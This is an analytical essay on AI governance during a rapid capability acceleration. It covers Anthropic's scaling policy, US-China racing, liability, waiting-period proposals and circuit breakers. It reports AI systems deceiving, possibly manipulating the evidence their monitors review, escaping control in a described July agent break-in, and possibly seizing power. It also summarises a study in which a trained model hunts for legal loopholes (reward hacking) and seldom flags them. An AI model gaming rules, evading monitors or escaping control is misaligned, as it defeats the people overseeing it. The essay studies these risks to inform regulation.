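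Kwon and Casper also describe a circular problem. An official cannot establish that a law covers a company without knowing how much computation the company has used and for what, but can demand this information only from companies the law covers. New York's law partly solves this by making large developers register with the state, though the register does not show what models they have. Employees can report what they see, and SB 53 protects some who do, but they must first recognise that something is wrong.

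This ignorance is avoidable. The American nuclear regulator keeps inspectors at power plants, and drug companies must submit their trial plans before they test a drug on people. Legislators could have demanded similar access to AI companies but chose not to.

Some companies disclose more than the law requires. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises a risk report every three to six months, which must cover any internal model that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic starts using such a model between reports, it will publish a discussion of the risks within 30 days of deciding that the model qualifies. But Anthropic itself decides whether a model qualifies, and it also chooses what to redact, as it did with METR's assessment.

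A company may eventually have trouble seeing what its own models do. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that autonomous work could outpace human reviewers' ability to monitor it. The company's search for security incidents over the summer covered about 481 million transcripts. A person reading one a minute during ordinary working hours would need about 4,000 years to finish. Anthropic therefore plans to use AI to check the records of its AI development, but it acknowledges in its policy that advanced AI systems might manipulate the evidence. Inspectors stationed at the company would face the same difficulty. Giving them access solves the problem of secrecy, but they would still have too much to review, and an explosion would add to it.

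### Anthropic's pause commitment

Even officials with full information might not act, and companies might not restrain themselves in the meantime. In 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached certain levels of ability. It withdrew that commitment on 24 February 2026. In its new policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports.

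The old promise was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level without equivalent ones. Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a clear lead in building a model that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It will also delay if every rival with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic cannot match their safety. It makes no such promise if a careless rival is close behind, when the pressure to hurry would be greatest.

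The promises to delay apply to models that could double the earlier pace of AI progress. METR estimated roughly that speedup at Anthropic eight months later. The company had therefore loosened its commitment shortly before it might have had to act on it.

Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than competition. It said it had often been unable to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. It had supported a laboratory trial of whether AI helps people with dangerous biology, but such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. It also complained that government action on AI safety had been slow, and said that one company could not meet some of the strictest security standards alone. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could have forced the company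 to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop work. A statute that relied on a company's own assessment would create the same incentive.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and some considered every AI company's safety commitments worthless. Williams and Freund were also critical at first, but came to think that being honest about constraints was better than keeping a promise the company would not honor. By the end of May, Anthropic had revised the policy three more times. A company can update its rules much faster than a legislature can, which also lets it weaken them quickly.

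This episode is good evidence against relying on voluntary promises, but weaker evidence against law. Anthropic's complaint was that its rivals would not stop, and a statute could make all the companies in one country stop together. The policy says it would probably be best for outside bodies to judge the safety of every relevant developer. Competition between companies makes law ineffective only if the government refuses to bind them or if the important rivals are abroad.

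### Governments in the race

In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic renewed their calls for the United States to coordinate an AI slowdown with China. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports that both governments rejected the idea. President Trump wrote that the only guardrail America needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. On the same day, China's foreign ministry called the American debate "fear-mongering", and some in China suspected that a slowdown was meant to preserve the American lead. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that two days after meeting Xi, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it was leading China by a lot. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) judged that Congress was too divided to pass significant safety legislation before a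 major incident.

The reluctance also affects budgets. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, puts the federal AI testing centre's budget at about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion the Food and Drug Administration spends on overseeing drugs. The centre's testing is voluntary. She writes that the Commerce Department, which houses the centre, also took no action for a year on a case of suspected chip smuggling.

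Governments feared losing arms races long before AI, so this problem does not depend on an explosion, but an explosion would make agreements harder to reach. Suppose a government gives a score of 4 to a joint slowdown, 3 to racing while its rival slows down, 1 to both countries racing, and 0 to slowing down alone. If it believes that the rival will keep an agreement with probability $q$, then slowing down is the better choice when

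$$4q > 3q + (1-q)$$

which means that $q$ must be above one half. Now suppose that AI is improving so fast that a country that slowed down alone might never catch up, and the score for that outcome falls from 0 to −5. The government then needs to be more than 86% sure of its rival before it slows down. The scores are invented, but they show why a treaty that was good enough at an ordinary pace might not be good enough in an explosion. Better inspections could raise $q$.

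Inspections would not persuade a government that preferred racing alone to a joint slowdown, because in this example it would race however much it trusted its rival. Trump's remarks in September suggest that he saw the choice this way. That preference could change after an election or a frightening incident, but it is a serious obstacle to any law that depends on the federal government, and better drafting would not remove it.

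### Harm that nobody can pay for

Even a government that refuses to restrain AI companies usually lets injured people sue them. But *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) cites the legal economist Steven Shavell's point that a company has no reason to care about liability beyond the value of its assets. Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" when it can't pay the damages it owes.

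Even an enormous company can be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay for all the harm it causes. Suppose a company is worth $1.5 trillion, the valuation Kornbluh gives for Anthropic when it went public, and its research has a one in a thousand chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can lose only what it is worth, so its own expected loss is $1.5 billion. It would refuse to spend $5 billion on a precaution worth $10 billion to everyone else. If the harm killed most people or brought down the government, there might be nobody left to sue and no court to hear the case. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible.

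His remedy is to make companies pay earlier. LawAI, a research institute that studies law and AI, describes how this would work. If an AI system did a small amount of harm that could easily have become a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages for the risk the company had taken. Suppose a runaway agent does $2 million of damage, and the court finds a one in ten thousand chance that it could have done $10 trillion in damage. The company would owe an extra $1 billion, which it could pay. Such a rule might cover incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face.

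The one in ten thousand is hard to estimate. No such catastrophe has happened, so the experts on each side could honestly give figures a hundred times apart. In the United States, the award might also violate the Constitution. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, and here they would be 500 times as large, though the Court has also let juries consider harm that could have happened. The scheme also depends on near-misses, so if the most dangerous failures come without smaller ones first, companies will have paid nothing when the catastrophe happens. And a company might prevent the small incidents that lead to lawsuits without making the catastrophe less likely.

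Compulsory insurance could help too. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) summarises Weil's current plan, which combines punitive damages, strict liability and insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous abilities. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, would require cover specifically for catastrophes, ideally from a single specialised insurer jointly owned by the AI companies. He would not let a company meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owned. Even a specialised insurer could run out of money in a large enough catastrophe.

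Liability is less sensitive to speed than licensing. A company that expects to pay damages in three years has a reason to be careful today. But this works only if the company expects the court to still have power over it then. A company that thought superintelligence was a year away might believe that by the time of the judgment it would be too rich to care about the damages, or that nobody would be able to collect them.

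### The loophole experiment

A company can also keep to the wording of a law while defeating its purpose, and AI may make this easier. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models would find loopholes without being asked to. The researchers built 72 simulated settings, each with written rules, a role for the model and a score for it to maximise. They based 32 of these on real regulations with loopholes that authorities had later closed by amendment. They removed the amendments and kept them as an answer key. They also invented 20 settings with planted loopholes, and retold each in a fictional world to make another 20.

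The main model they trained was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small one that anyone can download. It proposed strategies in ordinary language, and a second model simulated the consequences and scored them. The training rewarded strategies that scored well without breaking the written rules. Whenever a strategy succeeded, the system added a rule against it and started another round.

Across the 32 historical settings, the model's strategies matched an average of 61.25% of the real amendments. Four other open models matched between 46% and 52%. In a setting about drug patents, the model found loopholes in roughly the order American authorities had dealt with them, through a 2003 statute and a 2013 Supreme Court ruling. It then found others that bills now before Congress would close.

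Adding rules did not solve the problem. When Liu and colleagues extended five of the settings from 10 rounds to 100, the model was still finding new loopholes at the end. Its later strategies often kept the old trick but adopted the language of the new rules. Raising the penalties delayed the first successful loophole but did little to reduce how many the model eventually found. The model's own safeguards also helped little. It often refused direct requests for loopholes but hardly ever refused when told to maximise a score, and it flagged only 37% of the loopholes when asked to review its own strategies.

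After training on rewards, the model matched 61.25% of the amendments, but the same model matched 53.75% without that training when the researchers sampled many answers from it. The historical loopholes are public, so the model's pretraining data may have included them. In the fictional settings, repeated sampling did better than training, by about 61% to 52%. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models can produce loopholes than that training on rewards makes them much better at it. Legislators should still worry, because a company may need only to sample an ordinary model repeatedly to find loopholes.

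The simulation also left out most of what happens when people exploit a loophole. It had no investigators and no judge who could rule a clever scheme unlawful because it defeated the rule's purpose. Another AI model wrote the new rules, many of which forbade only the visible features of a strategy. A good human drafter might have done better. The researchers did not test the leading companies' closed models, and they present their results as evidence of a mechanism, not as a measurement of real damage. They also suggest legislators could run the same search on a bill before passing it.

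### Warships and chips

People got around arms treaties and export controls long before they had AI to help. The Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's new armoured ships to 10,000 tons, which the victors expected would lead to small coastal defence ships. Germany instead built "pocket battleships" with guns larger than any cruiser's, and lied about their weight, which was above the limit. The treaty also banned Germany from having an air force, so it secretly trained pilots in the Soviet Union. In the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of computers above a certain performance, but buyers could avoid the limit by connecting many ordinary machines that fell below it.

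US export controls on AI chips show how a company can adapt to a rule faster than the government can revise it. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of chips that were both powerful and quick at exchanging data with one another. By early November, Nvidia was offering the A800, a version of its A100 chip with connections slow enough to meet the new limit. The H800 followed. The government restricted these chips in October 2023 by changing how it measured chips. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new rule, and the government did not require a licence for it until April 2025. The controls still had some effect, because the permitted chips were worse than the originals. But the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which came close to the best American models, on about 2,000 H800s.

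If a company takes $f$ months to find a gap in a rule, a government takes $g$ months to close it, and there is always another gap to find, then the rule has an open gap for a fraction $g/(f+g)$ of the time. With one month for the company and eleven for the government, that is 92%. If AI let the company find each gap in three days, the figure would rise only to 99%. If AI instead let the government close each gap in a month, it would fall to 50%. If both became ten times faster, it would stay at 92%. A government this slow therefore has much more to gain from AI than the companies do, but there is a danger that only the companies will use it.

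A company can adopt a new model the day it finishes training, whereas a government department has to follow rules on procurement, security and fair procedure. Developers of frontier models also have them first, and under the June executive order they need not share them. Companies can study every word of a public statute while keeping their own conduct private. Much of the law also works only because lawyers are expensive. If cheap AI advice let thousands of people bring inventive arguments at once, courts would take weeks over each while the disputed conduct continued. This would do the most damage to standards such as "reasonable care", because judges have to apply them case by case.

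The state has the advantage of deciding what counts as compliance. A legislature can forbid an activity unless an agency permits it, which leaves less room for workarounds than a list of prohibitions does. It can let courts look past the form of a transaction to its purpose, as many countries do for tax avoidance, or create a specialised tribunal with judges who understand the technology. Officials can also spend months searching a draft for loopholes before anyone outside sees it. American export-control officials can already issue some rules before taking comments, though companies then have to comply with rules that may be unclear. In other areas, American agencies have less freedom to fill gaps in the law, because the Supreme Court has told judges to stop deferring to agencies' reading of it, as Kornbluh notes.

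A government that prepared could probably keep a few important AI laws ahead of the people trying to evade them. It would need access to models about as good as theirs, the power to amend rules within days, and enough judges. It could not do the same for all laws, most of which have never been searched for loopholes with a capable AI. If legal institutions stay as they are, the companies will have the advantage.

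### The part that speed plays

If AI progress returned to its earlier pace, companies would still use unreleased models where no official could see them. Governments would still fear their rivals, and no company could pay for the damage from a catastrophe. Legislators have had time to deal with some of these problems and have not.

Speed matters most for the law's ability to correct itself. Ordinary laws are full of mistakes, which people tolerate because a court or legislature can usually fix them before they do too much damage. In an explosion, the correction might come only after a company using the loophole no longer needed it. A badly drafted definition that would ordinarily have been a nuisance for two years could then decide the outcome.

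The case that law fails is therefore convincing for the laws in force in December 2026, which give officials little information about internal research and take months or years to amend. It is less convincing for the laws that a legislature could pass before an explosion. A country could require inspections and insurance and make its laws faster to amend without anyone else's agreement. But it could not remove the fear of a foreign rival alone, and that fear may also stop it from making those changes.

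## 2026: proposals for law that acts before or during an explosion

Most 2026 proposals would have legislators act before anyone has proof that an explosion is under way. People have disagreed about whether legislators should act that early since before anyone had measured an acceleration.

### When to regulate

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later helped write President Trump's AI Action Plan, argued in 2024 that California's SB 1047 was premature. In Hyperdimensional's *The Timing of AI Regulation*, he wrote that anyone who thinks waiting is reckless has to believe three things. The first is that AI models will jump from doing little harm to doing catastrophic harm. The second is that the dangerous models will be out of control, because a developer has published one openly or guarded it badly, or because a hostile group has built its own. The third is that politicians will stay indifferent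 while this happens, probably over 6 to 18 months. Ball found the first belief fairly plausible but did not accept the third, pointing out that the American government took extensive control of daily life within weeks during the pandemic.

He also thinks early rules are hard to undo. In September 2025, he told the podcast host Wiblin that "regulation invites path dependency". A law that burdened freely downloadable models, for example, might leave a few companies in control of all the powerful AI, which worries him more than rogue machines do. He put the chance of superintelligence within twenty years at 80 to 90%, so he was not assuming slow progress. He did support SB 53, the milder successor to SB 1047, and favours measures that would help whichever danger turns out to be real.

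Others share his concern about early laws. Lawfare warns that laws written for one technology "tend to be brittle" because their categories soon go out of date. In *A Moving Target*, Leicht treats the EU's AI Act as an example. But he also opposed a sweeping moratorium on AI regulation, because he thought governments might need to act urgently at any time.

Ball expected companies to control their unpublished models well, partly because they can monitor how customers use them, but OpenAI later lost control of its own agents in the Hugging Face incident without realising it. His prediction about governments was somewhat more accurate. California sued OpenAI within about four months and the White House obtained a voluntary accord, though Congress did not pass a law.

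Faster research weakens the case for waiting, because it shortens the time Ball expected governments to have. Suppose that at the earlier pace, a catastrophe would come a year after the first clear evidence of danger. If progress is twice as fast, which is METR's estimate for Anthropic, legislators have six months. If it is ten times as fast, they have about five weeks. Congress passed the 2008 bank rescue in less time, but the Treasury had already drafted a plan. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. Ball acknowledged in 2024 that if radically new abilities were coming soon, "we may well need a novel policy regime".

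A pause can also come too early. In his September essay, Amodei argued that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak to show how a dangerous one might behave. Today's models can deceive and attack, so researchers could learn a lot from extra time with them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents like the one in July could take over much of the internet. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could seize power over a similar period and wants a pause now. These timelines are judgments, and forecasters disagree widely, but a legislature that took them seriously would have time to pass one bill at most.

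One compromise is to pass a law early but leave its most expensive duties inactive until evidence arrives. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes a strategy based on similar reasoning from the research organisation RAND. RAND wants the United States to pay now for expertise, monitoring and emergency plans that would suit several possible futures, since nobody knows how the next phase of AI will go. The compromise would not fully satisfy Ball, because even an inactive duty needs a definition, and companies and agencies would start to organise around it. But inspectors and emergency plans are much easier to abandon than a licensing system.

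### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose acting without waiting for evidence. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Such a ban is well suited to a fast explosion because it would already be in force when the explosion began, and officials would only have to detect and stop the forbidden work.

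The bill's weakness is its definition of superintelligence. Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) objects that the bill covers systems that already exist. The bill sets a low bar, AI that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks. Amodei (2026) supports the objection in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which says that AI was surpassing human abilities "in domain after domain". If the definition covers current products, officials would have to take them off the market or decline to enforce the law, and a company could not know which of its models were illegal. American courts can also strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids.

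Supporters of the bill can answer that a ban has to cover precursors to superintelligence, because an agency that waited for superintelligence itself would act too late. That is a good argument only if engineers can test for those precursors.

In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban is difficult because it has to draw a line. Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum that runs from routine coding with AI to a model that builds its successor with no human intervention or understanding (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). A ban on only the far end would be easy to evade, since a company could pay someone to approve each step without understanding it.

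### Amodei's five principles

Amodei proposed a waiting period in an outline for legislation he published on 30 November. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, lists the outline's five principles as risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits, and pacing the frontier.

A company would have to assess the risks whenever it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. This would largely close the loophole that lets a company avoid duties by never releasing its best model. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine frontier models, and the government could block a model's release, training or internal use. Embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside an AI company with employee-like access, would check whether its safeguards work as it describes. Under the speed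 limit, a company would have to wait a set time before using a much more capable model to help improve future ones. Under the last principle, a company whose model reached a certain level of ability could continue to train or deploy it only if safety and security improved to match.

These measures would act at different speeds. Evaluators would always be present, and the waiting period would start without any decision by an official. Blocking a model would be slower, because someone would have to judge its risk unacceptable, and Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, expects disputes about these judgments because the science of AI risk is so poor. He still supports the power to block models, since the alternative is to trust companies to judge their own work. But he would rather limit the computing power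 that companies may use for AI research, which inspectors could measure without deciding whether a model was safe.

Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, and he would keep companies liable for harm even if they complied with it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points. He mainly criticizes Amodei for asserting, without much argument, that careful companies can make the risks "very small". He also doubts Anthropic's strategy of staying near the front so that others will copy its safety practices. Staying there also gives rivals a reason to hurry, and Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate.

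Lifland thinks it would take many years, not one or two, to learn how to make superintelligence safe. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes that people can build it safely. They disagree about policy largely because they disagree about the technical problem. A national speed limit might provide a useful share of the time needed if a year of careful work would be enough, but no national law could provide enough time if the problem needs a decade.

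Dave Karpf attacked the idea of embedded evaluators in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), when Amodei first proposed it in September. Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects to an industry designing its own supervision. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have influence because a government sends them and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earned far less than the engineers they worked with, many would eventually apply for jobs at the company, and if AI investors paid them well, they would hardly be independent. He expects the evaluators' relationship with the company to resemble Arthur Andersen's with Enron, whose misleading accounts the accounting firm approved.

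The November outline addresses part of this because it would require all frontier companies to have evaluators and let the government act on their findings. It does not settle who would pay the evaluators. A legislature could charge the companies a fee and have a public agency hire the evaluators, much as fees from national banks fund the federal office that supervises them. METR's unpaid arrangement with Anthropic, by contrast, depends on donors and on the company's continued consent.

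Chan and colleagues recommend a longer list of measures. Companies would report how far they have automated their research, how fast AI is progressing, how they divide their research budgets, and whether AI takes part in high-stakes decisions. Governments should be able to monitor risky experiments, shut them down, and require companies to do AI research on computers cut off from other networks. Such isolation would have made the July break-in much harder. They also recommend emergency plans for cyberattacks, pandemics, sudden unemployment and the loss of control over an AI system.

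Unlike Amodei's, their speed limit would apply directly to the growth of capabilities. That is closer to what legislators care about, but it requires a reliable measure. Estimates of the acceleration at Anthropic varied widely with the method, so a company accused of exceeding the limit could hire an expert to dispute the measurement. A waiting period is a cruder limit, but a court can easily check whether a company observed it.

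### What a waiting period would do

Under Amodei's speed limit, as Lifland quotes it, a company would have to wait before using a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to enhance the capabilities of later ones. The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen it substantially.

If each generation of models needs help from the one before, the length of the wait limits how many generations can be built in a year. With a 90-day wait, at most four fit into 365 days. Assuming for illustration that each is 1.5 times as capable as the last, capability grows by a factor of at most $1.5^4$, or about five, in a year. The last column of the table also assumes that each generation takes 45 days to build after the wait ends.

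| Wait | Most generations in a year | Largest yearly gain | Yearly gain if each generation also takes 45 days to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | No limit | 27-fold |
| 14 days | 26 | 38,000-fold | 12-fold |
| 60 days | 6 | 11-fold | 4-fold |
| 90 days | 4 | 5-fold | 3-fold |

A 14-day wait hardly limits a company that can build models almost instantly, but it has some effect on one that needs weeks. A company might also respond to a longer wait by putting more improvements into each generation. The gain per generation would then be above 1.5, and the real limit would be looser than the one in the table.

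During a new model's 60-day wait, the company's researchers can continue working with the best model that has already completed its wait. If newer models double the speed of research every six months, a company restricted to a 60-day-old model works about 20% more slowly than it could with its newest one. If they double the speed every month, it works 75% more slowly. A fixed wait therefore slows research most when research would otherwise be accelerating fastest, which fits Amodei's description of it as a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the reaction.

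Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the total effect using a computer model from the AI Futures Project. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. Lifland also used the project's modelling, so his results are not independent confirmation. He found that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. He generously assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. These are median results with wide uncertainty. In September, Amodei had hoped for "an extra year or two" for safety work. By these estimates, his proposal would provide less than half a year.

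Anthropic has voluntarily adopted the 14-day version. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that this is much shorter than the wait Amodei recommends that the law require, and that the company may lengthen it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that Anthropic can still use the new model for safety and security work during the two weeks, and that it regards the rule as an experiment rather than a permanent commitment. In February the company withdrew its promise to pause, so outsiders have reason to take that qualification seriously.

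Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" in such a close race. Lifland estimates that this delays dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Both can be right, because a company can lose customers during a six-week delay while its researchers keep improving their methods, which makes the eventual training run better.

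The American lead over China also limits how long a delay a national law can impose. According to Parekh, Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China's. A delay of four or five months fits within that lead, but one of two years does not. To get more time than the lead allows, Congress would need to slow Chinese companies too, by agreement or by restricting their supply of chips.

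### Which models would have to wait

A company could try to avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. Suppose the law applied to any model at least 1.5 times as capable as its predecessor. A company could make three new versions in a row, each 1.4 times as capable as the last, and end up with a model 2.7 times as capable as the original without ever waiting.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests a better comparison. A family of models would become subject to the wait as soon as any version was substantially more capable than the last model to complete one. In the example, the second step would trigger it, because two gains of 1.4 make 1.96. To start the clock, the company would send an auditor a hash, which is a short fingerprint calculated from the model's exact weights. It could then use that version only for safety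 tests until the wait ended. A company could not escape by arguing that it had only improved an old model, because any substantial gain would count.

The company could keep training the model during the wait. annawang chose not to forbid this because developers would then submit fewer versions for testing. In an emergency, the auditor could let the company use one named version early, for example to stop another model that was already causing damage. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some faults take longer to find, such as those that appear only when many agents work together, as they did in July.

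Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would go further and require a company to offer a model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to help build its successor. He fears that companies will otherwise stop releasing their best models, because preparing a product takes effort that could go into research. Under his rule, the public and the government would see what the leading companies had, and thousands of users would look for faults. He argues that a model too dangerous for customers is also too dangerous to build the next model.

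The comparison works well for models that might act against their makers, but less well for models that people might misuse. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon may be fairly safe if only fifty vetted researchers can use it, but Patel's rule would give the company a strong reason to release it. He would let companies delay release while they build safeguards, and let them make the public version refuse advanced AI research so that foreign rivals could not use it to catch up. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improved. Patel's rule would also have barred it from using those models in capability research during the pause.

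### The antitrust suit

American antitrust law makes it risky for the leading companies to agree to slow down, even if they all want to. The law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay better products could be one. In September, Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

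On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders in effect made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slower development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow talks about safety, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work did not need to wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, later consulted antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

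The subscribers will have to prove that the companies agreed, since it is legal for rivals to hold the same opinion or to ask the government for the same law. Anthropic's wait is also easier to defend because the company adopted it alone. But even a weak lawsuit can discourage companies from discussing the details they would need to settle for a joint slowdown, such as when each will start its next training run.

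A statute would largely remove the antitrust problem. If the law requires every company to wait 60 days, companies that wait have not conspired with one another. Antitrust law is therefore a reason to prefer a compulsory speed limit to a voluntary one. Congress could also pass a narrow exemption for safety agreements, but companies might use it to protect their profits, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether an agreement served safety or profits.

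### Laws that change automatically

A 60-day wait might be too long today and too short in 2028, when Congress might not have time to amend it. *Adaptive AI Laws*, by Penn State law professor Martin Skladany, proposes three ways to write statutes that adjust without a new vote. A trigger brings a duty into force when something measurable happens, such as a model reaching a set score on a benchmark. A sliding scale makes a duty stricter as models become more capable. A decision tree contains different laws for different outcomes, so a legislature could enact a law that raises unemployment benefits if AI destroys jobs and improves sick leave if it creates them.

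Legislatures already use triggers. Since 1970, American law has automatically extended unemployment benefits in states where unemployment passes a certain level. Several AI companies have similarly promised to add a particular safeguard if a model gains some dangerous ability. Skladany considers these promises insufficient because they do not bind every company, carry no penalties, and let each company decide what is safe enough. He also argues that adaptive laws would give companies more certainty, since companies could read in advance what would happen at each stage.

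A legislature that can write responses to several possible futures does not have to guess which one will occur, which partly answers Ball's argument for waiting. But it has to imagine those futures, and a law that covers a hundred of them may still omit the one that matters. Ball's concern about path dependency also applies, because a company would lobby to keep a trigger it had learned to avoid.

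Adaptive law also depends on measurement. A statute might, for example, set the wait at 14 days when the acceleration factor is below 1.5, 60 days when it is between 1.5 and 2.5, and 90 days above that. METR's estimate for Anthropic would mean a 60-day wait, but the factors it considered plausible fell in all three bands. The assessment also took eleven weeks. At a factor of ten, more than two years' worth of progress would happen before the wait was set.

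A legislature could use figures that arrive faster, such as the computing power a company uses for research, though these are a weaker measure of danger. It could also reverse the default, so that the 90-day wait applies unless evaluators certify that progress is slow. Slow measurement would then hold up the company instead of delaying the law's effect. Companies would object to having to show that their progress is slow, but governments already require drug makers to show that a new drug is safe before they sell it.

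Software could enforce some duties even faster. If a company had registered the fingerprint of each model, the program that assigns work to its chips could refuse to run any research job that used a model still in its waiting period. This is a simple form of automated compliance, in which software carries out or checks a legal duty. The program would stop a forbidden job before it began, whereas a court might take two years to punish one. This would also be cheap, which weakens the objection that safety rules burden small companies.

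The program would have to allow only approved fingerprints, because even a tiny change to a model produces a new fingerprint, which a list of forbidden ones would miss. A fingerprint also cannot show what a job is for. Anthropic's rule lets a new model do safety research during the wait but not capability research. The two overlap, since a method that makes an agent follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful. Someone would have to decide which jobs qualified, and embedded evaluators are probably best placed to do it. They would also have to check that the company, which runs the software, had not altered it.

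### Circuit breakers

Stock exchanges have used automatic rules to control fast events for decades. After the crash of October 1987, American exchanges introduced circuit breakers, which stop all trading when prices fall too far, without an official having to decide. Under the present rules, a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close stops trading for 15 minutes, unless it is late in the day. A fall of 20% closes the market until the next morning.

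As the pandemic spread in March 2020, the index reached the 7% limit on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. Trading stopped and restarted as planned each time. On the first three days, the index closed lower than it had been at the halt, down 7.6%, 9.5% and 12% for the day. On the fourth, it recovered slightly to close down 5.2%. The halts gave traders time to read the news and correct their orders, and the index never reached the second limit. They did not prevent large losses, and the exchanges had not expected them to. A working group of exchanges and investment firms later concluded that the rules had worked as intended.

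China fared much worse in January 2016. Its new system stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The two limits were so close together that after the first halt, many investors rushed to sell before the second. On 7 January, the market closed for the day within half an hour of opening. Regulators suspended the system that night, after four trading days.

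AI companies might react to a badly designed trigger in the same way. If a law would stop large training runs once the acceleration factor reached three, a company that saw the factor approaching 2.9 would have a reason to start its largest run immediately. A sliding scale would reduce this incentive, because no single figure would make such a large difference.

The exchanges also have advantages that an AI regulator would lack. Everyone can see the index, which changes every second, a few exchanges can stop all the trading in their market, and a halt delays investors by only minutes. AI research has no comparable index, and a 15-minute halt would achieve nothing. For incidents, a regulator could use something closer to a circuit breaker. For example, if an agent reached the internet from a supposedly sealed test, the company's systems could stop all copies of that model until a person had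 examined the records. In July, an automatic stop in the first hour could have prevented most of the attack, but only if OpenAI had had a working alarm.

### Agreements between states

In June, Anthropic said it would support a pause under certain conditions. Several well-resourced laboratories at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to "agree to stop under the same conditions" (Fortune, 2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes this as an extremely complex form of arms control. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted by Scientific American, doubted that the company was sincere and thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. Anthropic's later delays count somewhat against that view, though they were short and voluntary.

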